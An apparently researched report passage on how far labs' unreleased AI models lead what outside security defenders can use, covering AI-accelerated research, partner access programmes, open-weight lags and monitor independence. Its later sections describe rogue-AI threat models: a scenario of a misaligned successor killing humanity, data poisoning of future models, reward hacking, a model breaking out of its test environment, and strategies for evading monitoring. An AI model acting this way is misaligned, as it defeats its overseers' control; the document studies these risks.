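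Model 2 was soon no longer Anthropic's newest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training it in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. In early November, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, all three were better than any model the public had seen. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

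### How an unreleased model speeds up its successor

The formula so far takes the rate r as given, but r may also depend on the gap, because the lab can use its newest model to help build the next one. The successor then arrives sooner and is better at the same work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Rodriguez adds that each round leaves less time to check a model before it starts helping to build another.

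Suppose the public gets a model 3.5 months after the lab does, and during that lag the rate of progress rises steadily from one doubling of task length every four months to one every two. The lab's model can then handle tasks about 2.5 times as long as the public's can, compared with 1.8 times if the rate had stayed at one doubling every four months. An outsider who knew the exact lag but used last year's rate would underestimate the gap in capability.

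Part of a lab's advantage comes from having the model first, and that part ends when the lab releases it. Another part comes from the scale at which the lab can run the model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. That is a loose guess, but it suggests that labs keep an advantage even after the public has the same model.

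OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much its researchers rely on AI. It reported that by mid-August 2026 its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday worked by a person in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. In August, researchers also ran more experiments each than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that they had much more computing power.

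Researchers also changed what work they gave the agents. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more training runs. Their success rates generally rose between January and July on both easier and harder tasks. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

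These figures measure activity and success on single tasks. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind them, because researchers will spend more and more of their time on the tasks that agents do worst, and because computing power is limited. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The figures also don't separate released models from unreleased ones, so they are better evidence that AI helps with research than that an unreleased model helps much more than a released one.

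### Is research at Anthropic twice as fast?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In April, the company judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. The model's gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed them to factors other than AI speeding up research. If that is right, the largest gap with good public evidence did not come mainly from the feedback loop.

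By August, Anthropic believed that AI was making research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

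In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On AECI alone, the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

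METR's central estimate and Anthropic's August statement are closer than they look, because they use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's rate of progress with its past rate, whereas Anthropic compared it with the rate it would have now without AI. If four fifths of the extra progress comes from AI, then without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. AI would therefore be making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is less than double.

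The size of the gap depends more on the total speedup than on its cause. At twice the old rate, a lag of 3.5 months contains as much progress as seven months used to. If the length of tasks that models can handle also grew twice as fast, METR's doubling time would halve to about 65 days, and the lab's model could handle tasks about three times as long as the public's. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speedup, those tasks would be from about two to more than five times as long.

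Unreleased models also affect estimates of how fast AI is progressing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In thezvi's reading, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate had otherwise stayed the same. That argument fails once the internal models are included. Without access to the newest models, outsiders therefore risk underestimating both current capability and the speed of progress.

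METR gives two reasons for caution about its result, according to Infobae. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A third reason is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as necessary to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

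### OpenAI's pretraining record

Data from a second lab, OpenAI, show a similar change by a very different measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the lab's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, here in OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and by November 2026 the company had a model below 0.8.

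Most of the recent fall in perplexity happened within months. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, then a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. It also notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model, which directly shows an internal lead. OpenAI describes the change in 2026 as a steep acceleration.

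A steep fall in loss does not mean capability grew as fast. Loss does not reflect anything a lab does after pretraining, including the training in step-by-step reasoning that produced much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is a product of how loss was measured. thezvi doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

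Pachocki's account of what happened as the loss fell gives more reason to doubt that a single figure can describe the lead. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another. Nobody had known in advance that this ability would appear at that level. An internal model may therefore have an ability that a public model lacks, even if their losses differ by only a few hundredths of a point, and nobody can tell from the size of that difference which ability it will be.

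OpenAI credits the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. It also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. This is a weaker claim for the feedback loop than METR's 80% figure for Anthropic. The two labs may differ, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

### Faster coding and faster research

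The case for a strong feedback loop relies heavily on coding, where the gains are easiest to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain. If coding filled half of a researcher's week and agents made that half eight times faster, the researcher would finish the week's work only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

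METR researcher Kwa (2026) gets a somewhat higher estimate. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree. Doubling researchers' output also doesn't double the speed of research, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. This suggests that an unreleased model helps far more than one of the released class, but METR considered the evidence very weak, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised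 an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted even the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, if that means AI was as valuable as having everyone work four times as fast.

Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had actually made them 19% slower. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but the size of the misjudgement is a good reason to discount self-reported speedups.

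AI agents contributed little when METR tested them on a real research contest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, at an estimated cost of roughly 2,500 dollars for each further 1%. METR gave six models up to 10,000 dollars per run. The best two were GPT-5.5, which sped up training by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8, which sped it up by about 1.5%. The agents started from heavily optimised code, and both models have since been overtaken, but this kind of work has to speed up for the feedback loop to be strong.

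Real work also seems harder for AI than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in practice are much shorter than METR's chart implies, and that the difference is growing. In Naam's comparison, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. If task length on real work doubles more slowly, a given lag in months means a smaller gap in capability than the table above suggests.

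Lee suggests that the two differ because benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while a task at work is often tied to other tasks and other people. Its goal may shift, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Much of AI research is messy in this way. In METR's own experiments, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

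All of these outside tests used models that the public could run, so they can't rule out that Model 4 is much better at research. But they make it less likely that AI is close to doing the whole job. METR also heard inside Anthropic that AI mostly assists people, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident in the result.

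Doubts about the feedback loop mainly affect forecasts of future progress. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on AECI, so a customer waiting for the next release is correspondingly further behind, whether or not AI caused the speedup. If it came from a run of good human research, progress could slow again and the gap could shrink, but if AI caused it, the gap is likely to keep widening even if labs release their models as promptly as they do now.

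## Which models outside defenders can use

The third premise is that outside defenders must use released or older models. This is true of nearly all of them, though labs let some companies use a model before its release. When a security team uses a leading released model through its developer, filters may block the team's most important questions. The team can avoid those filters by downloading an open-weight model, but these are usually months behind the leading models.

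### Partners in a limited release

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but gave it to the partners in Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Field's *A new Anthropic model found security problems* names Nvidia, Google, Amazon Web Services and Apple among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, and on 2 June it invited about 150 more, in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

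The first partners got Mythos Preview six weeks after Anthropic's staff did and nine weeks before the public got a comparable model. On 9 June they could switch to Claude Mythos 5, which is the publicly available Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity filters.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. One bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

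Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were high or critical.

Few of these flaws had been fixed by the time of the update. Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. For flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance gives 97 patches for 1,596 reports. Anthropic said that most projects were still early in the customary 90 days before disclosure, and that its count missed patches released without a public notice. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier still found the numbers odd and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead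 of releasing details. After five months, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, reported many discrepancies in the project's public ledger, though it agreed that such tools are valuable for finding bugs.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a vulnerability from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at building exploits (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Its advantage at finding vulnerabilities was harder to establish, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, had already run several AI scanners on it, and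 Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity.

Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, so early access to Mythos Preview may have helped them less than its lead in building exploits suggests. It did save them labour by raising fewer false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because the model can build exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real.

OpenAI's programme for defenders has mainly offered fewer restrictions rather than earlier access to new models. In May 2026 OpenAI described three levels of access. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Defenders who joined Trusted Access for Cyber got the same model with more precise safeguards, suited to reviewing code and analysing malware. Specialists authorised to test systems by attacking them could use a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In OpenAI's example of the difference, a user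 asked for a working demonstration of a publicly known flaw. The default model's safeguards flagged the chat and prompted the user to apply for trusted access.

In August OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber and more partners to its Daybreak programme. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among them. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* describes the programme's two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers everyday defence such as incident response and testing patches, and Daybreak Red covers riskier work such as confirming that an exploit runs. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6-Cyber with finding a serious flaw in Chrome, which Google fixed, and more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a well-known operating system.

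GPT-5.6 itself had been generally available for a month by then. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Daybreak members got it about four days before other paying customers. So these partners avoid some filters but wait almost as long as the public for a new model.

Even a Glasswing partner can use only the models that Anthropic chooses to share. A partner that had the same models as Anthropic's staff in April could be behind again by the summer, when the company finished training Model 2.

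The two programmes also reach few organisations directly. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members in June. Its members' work protects many others, since a repaired browser is safer for everyone who installs the update. OpenAI's partners also build its models into products they sell. CrowdStrike, for example, uses them to assess risks in its customers' cloud systems, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. A hospital can benefit from a restricted model without having access to it, as long as its supplier covers the problem it faces.

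### When safeguards block a defender

Fable 5's filters redirect security requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so its public release did not give ordinary defenders a Mythos-class model for security work. In Anthropic's tests, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete multi-step cyber operations, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%.

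Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions affected is an average over all customers, most of whom never ask about hacking. Almost all of a security team's questions are about hacking, so the share of its sessions affected must be much higher. The same problem arises in biology, where people designing the defences Buterin wants against engineered plagues would have been working with Opus 4.8 unless they had special access.

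Filters can also block defenders during an attack, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents that broke into its systems ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that the company's security team then tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of live attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

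The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes a statement in which Hugging Face named a second benefit, that the attacker's data did not have to leave its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone’s permission".

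Claude was a sensible first choice for Hugging Face because it was close to the public frontier and came from a different developer than the attacking models, which gave it some independence from them. But the safeguards made Claude useless to the company, which had to continue with a weaker model.

Vetting programmes can prevent this if a defender joins before the attack. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without certain safeguards, and OpenAI's trusted access programme serves the same purpose. But an organisation that has never considered itself a target is unlikely to have applied.

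Some defenders also worry that a model they depend on will change or disappear. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of the security company Hacktron complain more about hidden restrictions, which make a model worse at security work without users knowing why, than about Fable's open refusals. They also mention export controls, like the order that took Fable 5 offline in June. Hacktron tested eight models on an application with 15 known and patched bugs, and found that the best closed models beat the open-weight ones by a narrow margin. Hacktron wants to reduce its dependence on the labs, so it has a reason to see the margin as narrow, but its worry about losing access is well founded.

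### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. Their results range from four to ten months, depending mostly on which ability they test and whether developers could see the test questions in advance.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading closed models in general ability by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The lag was the time between the two dates. This method favours open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of resampled datasets. If the open-weight model's central estimate has to be strictly higher than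 the closed model's, the average lag is six months. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight model scored an average of 8 points below the leading closed model, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI warns that the true lag may be longer, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to them. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies,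 some of which run them badly.

A new kind of attack is like a private test, because nobody has trained a model on that exact problem. The longer estimate is therefore probably safer for defenders to plan with.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had been catching up.

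Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure, at the upper end of that range. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits.

| Measurement | Open-weight models | Lag |
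|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| 17 benchmarks, public questions | first to reach each score | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private questions | first to reach each score | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

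In US government tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than in hacking, the reverse of the order in Epoch AI's two figures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar on cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, which was four months older (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Developers choose what to train their models for, so a single release can reverse the order.

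A model only a few months behind the leading ones can still do much worse on the hardest tasks. In July AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models gained full control of the program in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 came closer in the simulated company network, where it averaged 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have had those models' full advantage over Kimi K3.

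Open-weight models are much closer to the best closed models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The security company Semgrep tested models on a common mistake in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, and the best Claude model scored 37%. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media, in *More Mythos-like models are coming*, that no open-weight model was yet close to Mythos at turning a flaw into a working exploit.

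More recent tests suggest that the gap in attacking ability has shrunk. In November the testing company Vals had models attack simulated company networks. A DeepSeek open-weight model completed 73% of the tasks on average, compared with 81% for OpenAI's best restricted cybersecurity model (The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*). These scores can't be converted into a lag in months, and models that follow given steps on a mock network may differ more against a live opponent. Still, a defender with no special access could by then download a model close to the one OpenAI reserved for trusted partners.

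Open-weight models can also have a release lag. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Adding the two lags

All of these measurements compare open-weight models with models that people outside the lab could test. The lab's staff had those models earlier. If staff have a model for L months before the public does, and open-weight models need another O months to match it, then users of open-weight models wait

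T = L + O

For Mythos-class models, L was about 3.5 months, ending with the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. Adding Epoch AI's general lag of four months makes T about 7.5 months, so an open-weight model of the same general ability would be due around 9 October. With the stricter lag of six months, T is about 9.5 months and the model would be due in December.

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 129 days, which is METR's long-run estimate, an unreleased model with a 7.5-month lead over open-weight models can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as they can. The ratio is 1.8 when the unreleased model is compared with the public model. If progress is twice as fast and the lags stay the same, the ratio for open-weight models is more than 11.

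The sum is valid only if O starts where L ends. Epoch AI's general figure meets this condition reasonably well, because its index covers only models with enough public test results and Epoch AI warns that it misses models the labs withhold. But the cybersecurity index, as Epoch AI described it in June, included the version of Mythos Preview that went to Glasswing partners on 7 April. For an open-weight model that catches up with Mythos Preview on that index, the lag is counted from 7 April, so only the six weeks before then should be added. With a lag of six to seven months, the total is about 7.5 to 8.5 months. Adding the full fifteen weeks would count the nine weeks between April and June twice.

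The two lags being added must also come from the same model. Outside testers received Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release, and GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short tasks 131 days after that release. Someone using GLM-5.2 on its first day therefore had abilities that Anthropic had possessed for at least 143 days, or 4.7 months. Adding Mythos Preview's fifteen weeks to the 131 days instead would have given almost eight months, but it would have combined an ordinary model's lag with an exceptional model's.

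An average lag is a poor guide to when others will match an unusually large jump. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That is later than the October date from the simple sum, but Anthropic was forecasting when many companies, not just the fastest, would catch up.

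| Defender | Model for security work | Wait behind Anthropic's staff for Mythos-class ability |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partner | Mythos Preview | 6 weeks |
| Ordinary customer, unfiltered question | Fable 5 | 15 weeks |
| Ordinary customer, filtered question | Opus 4.8 | still waiting after 15 weeks |
| User of open-weight models | best one available | about 7.5 months or more (estimate) |

### Cost and adoption

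Defenders who have access to a model still need time and money to use it. Open-weight models are cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the same money, a defender can run the cheaper model many more times, which helps when searching a large amount of code.

Those prices are for models hosted by another company. A defender who wants to keep sensitive data on its own machines, as Hugging Face did, needs powerful computers and people who can run them. An organisation with only consumer hardware has to use smaller models, which Epoch AI estimated in 2025 match frontier models within a year. Such a defender may be further behind than the tables show.

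The software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. In Semgrep's tests, the biggest differences came from giving a model tools that directed it to the parts of a program attackers could reach, rather than simply asking it to find bugs. Anthropic has offered other customers' security teams, on request, the tools that Glasswing partners used, so defenders with older models can gain some of the partners' advantage.

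People then have to check and fix what the models find. Serious open-source bugs that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies moved faster with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, largely because they were repairing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers. A better model would have done little to help the overworked maintainers. OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative tries to help them directly, and ITPro reports that more than 30 open-source projects have joined, including Python and curl.

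A finished patch does not protect anyone until it reaches their computer. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turn them into working exploits for about $1,000 each. It did this for six Firefox releases. An attacker can therefore use a model that anyone can download to strike before the update arrives. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the objection that criminals can change their methods in a week but hospitals cannot. Giving every defender a better model may therefore not be enough to protect them.

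### Strength against independence

A defender who wants the smallest capability gap should use the newest model available from the lab that developed the rogue system. That model is also the most likely to share the rogue system's flaws, since the two may come from the same pretraining run.

How much strength a defender should give up for independence depends on which attacks the other defences miss. Suppose the lab's monitor misses 10% of attacks, and a defender wants to add a second monitor.

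- A closely related model also misses 10% of attacks overall, but it misses 60% of those that got past the first monitor. Together the two let through 6%.
- An unrelated, weaker model misses 30% of all attacks, whatever the first monitor did. Together the two let through 3%.

The weaker model is the better addition here, although it misses three times as many attacks on its own. If it missed 70% of attacks, the pair would let through 7% and the related model would be better. These numbers are only illustrations. The better choice depends on how the weaker model's miss rate compares with the related model's miss rate on attacks that have already slipped through.

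The measured lags suggest that how much capability a defender gives up by using an independent model depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude at finding common flaws in code, so a defender would lose almost nothing by using it for that task, alongside Claude or instead of it. But Kimi K3 never gained full control of Chrome when building exploits for it, so a team that relied on it alone to confirm which browser flaws were dangerous would have missed the worst ones. A defender with enough money could use both kinds of model and have the independent one check the stronger one's work.

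Open-weight models may be less independent than their origins suggest, because some developers train them by distillation, using a leading model's answers to many questions. If Claude tended to overlook a certain kind of flaw, its answers would present code with that flaw as safe, and a model trained on enough of those answers would learn to overlook the flaw too. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude into competing models.

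Distillation may also leave out the abilities a defender wants most. A leading model's safeguards block or divert many questions about hacking, so a developer who trains a model on its answers gets few good examples of exploits. That would fit The Decoder's suggestion that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploits. As a defender, the distilled model would also have some of the leading model's blind spots without its strength in security.

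The developer of a distilled model usually does its own pretraining and adds data from other places, so the result is not simply a copy of the original model. A model distilled from Claude could still be fairly independent of a rogue system from OpenAI. A defender who wants an independent model needs to know whose outputs it was trained on, which is hard to find out from the model alone.

Where a model runs matters as well as how its developer trained it. A Glasswing partner's requests go to a service that Anthropic controls. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect misuse, and logs every time a person looks at that data. But a rogue system that had established itself on Anthropic's computers might be able to read the defenders' plans or interfere with the model answering them. An open-weight model on the defender's own machines avoids this danger, even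 if its training was not at all independent, and the lab that developed it cannot withdraw it.

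## Whether a rogue system would start inside a lab

The fourth premise is that a rogue system is likely to start from an unreleased model inside a lab. The evidence about which model it would start from differs from the evidence about where it would start. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems several times. An unreleased model carried out most of the largest attack, but released models took part in it and in other incidents, and some of the agents were working in outside testers' systems.

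There are good reasons to expect a rogue system to emerge inside a lab. The newest models usually exist nowhere else, and staff often give them wide permissions. Labs also have enormous computing resources, which 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes as an attractive target for a misaligned system. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that release is no longer the important barrier, because a smart misaligned model will cause harm earlier, during training or internal tests.

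### Passing goals on to a successor

A model that helps build its successors could do harm long after the lab has retired it. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that an AI system would find it easier to take over the world after its public release than from inside a lab, so a takeover would probably come after release. But the system's goals would depend on those of the internal model that did the research used to build it. In *AI 2027*, for example, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, and in 2030 one of its descendants kills off humanity, which testing that descendant in 2030 could not have prevented.

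AI Futures Project doubts that a lab would refuse to release such a system, because a very capable system might behave well in tests or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to delay its release, and competitors would be pressing ahead. Even without a release, the system might escape, or thieves might steal its parameters.

The argument depends on how much research the internal model does without people checking it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists "poisoning the training data of future models" among six ways the model could do serious damage from inside the company. To give a successor a lasting bad goal, Mythos Preview would have to corrupt enough data to change the successor's behaviour, but not so much that people became suspicious, and each example would have to look innocent. Anthropic had seen essentially no sign that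 the model had this goal, and did not yet trust Claude with any critical part of its research without human review. But it rated its checks on training data as only weak protection, partly because its automatic filters did not cover all the data.

A successor can also inherit bad tendencies without deliberate poisoning. Labs train new models on the outputs of older ones, and Anthropic notes that this often passes on the older model's tendencies. It left this route out of its analysis of deliberate poisoning because it expected to handle inherited faults like any other fault in a new model. Outsiders defending against the successor would face the same problem whether its faults were inherited or deliberately introduced.

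Flawed training tasks can also cause rogue behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 of the company's own training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. In April, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, some of which made cheating possible. An AI system that wrote such environments could make the same mistakes and harm its successor, even if it had no bad goal itself.

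These findings make the argument more plausible for bad habits than for a secret goal that persists across model generations. They also show that a lab has chances to intervene. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier version.

### METR's study of four companies

The broadest study of whether agents inside labs could go rogue is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Each also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each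 company. After each company approved which private details could be published, METR wrote a public report on all four.

METR assessed companies rather than individual models so that it could repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a model release. It asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. "Means" refers to the harmful actions the agents were able to take, "motive" refers to whether they might attempt them, and "opportunity" refers to whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

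The agents had some of the abilities they would need to go rogue. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In one test, a METR researcher wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart.

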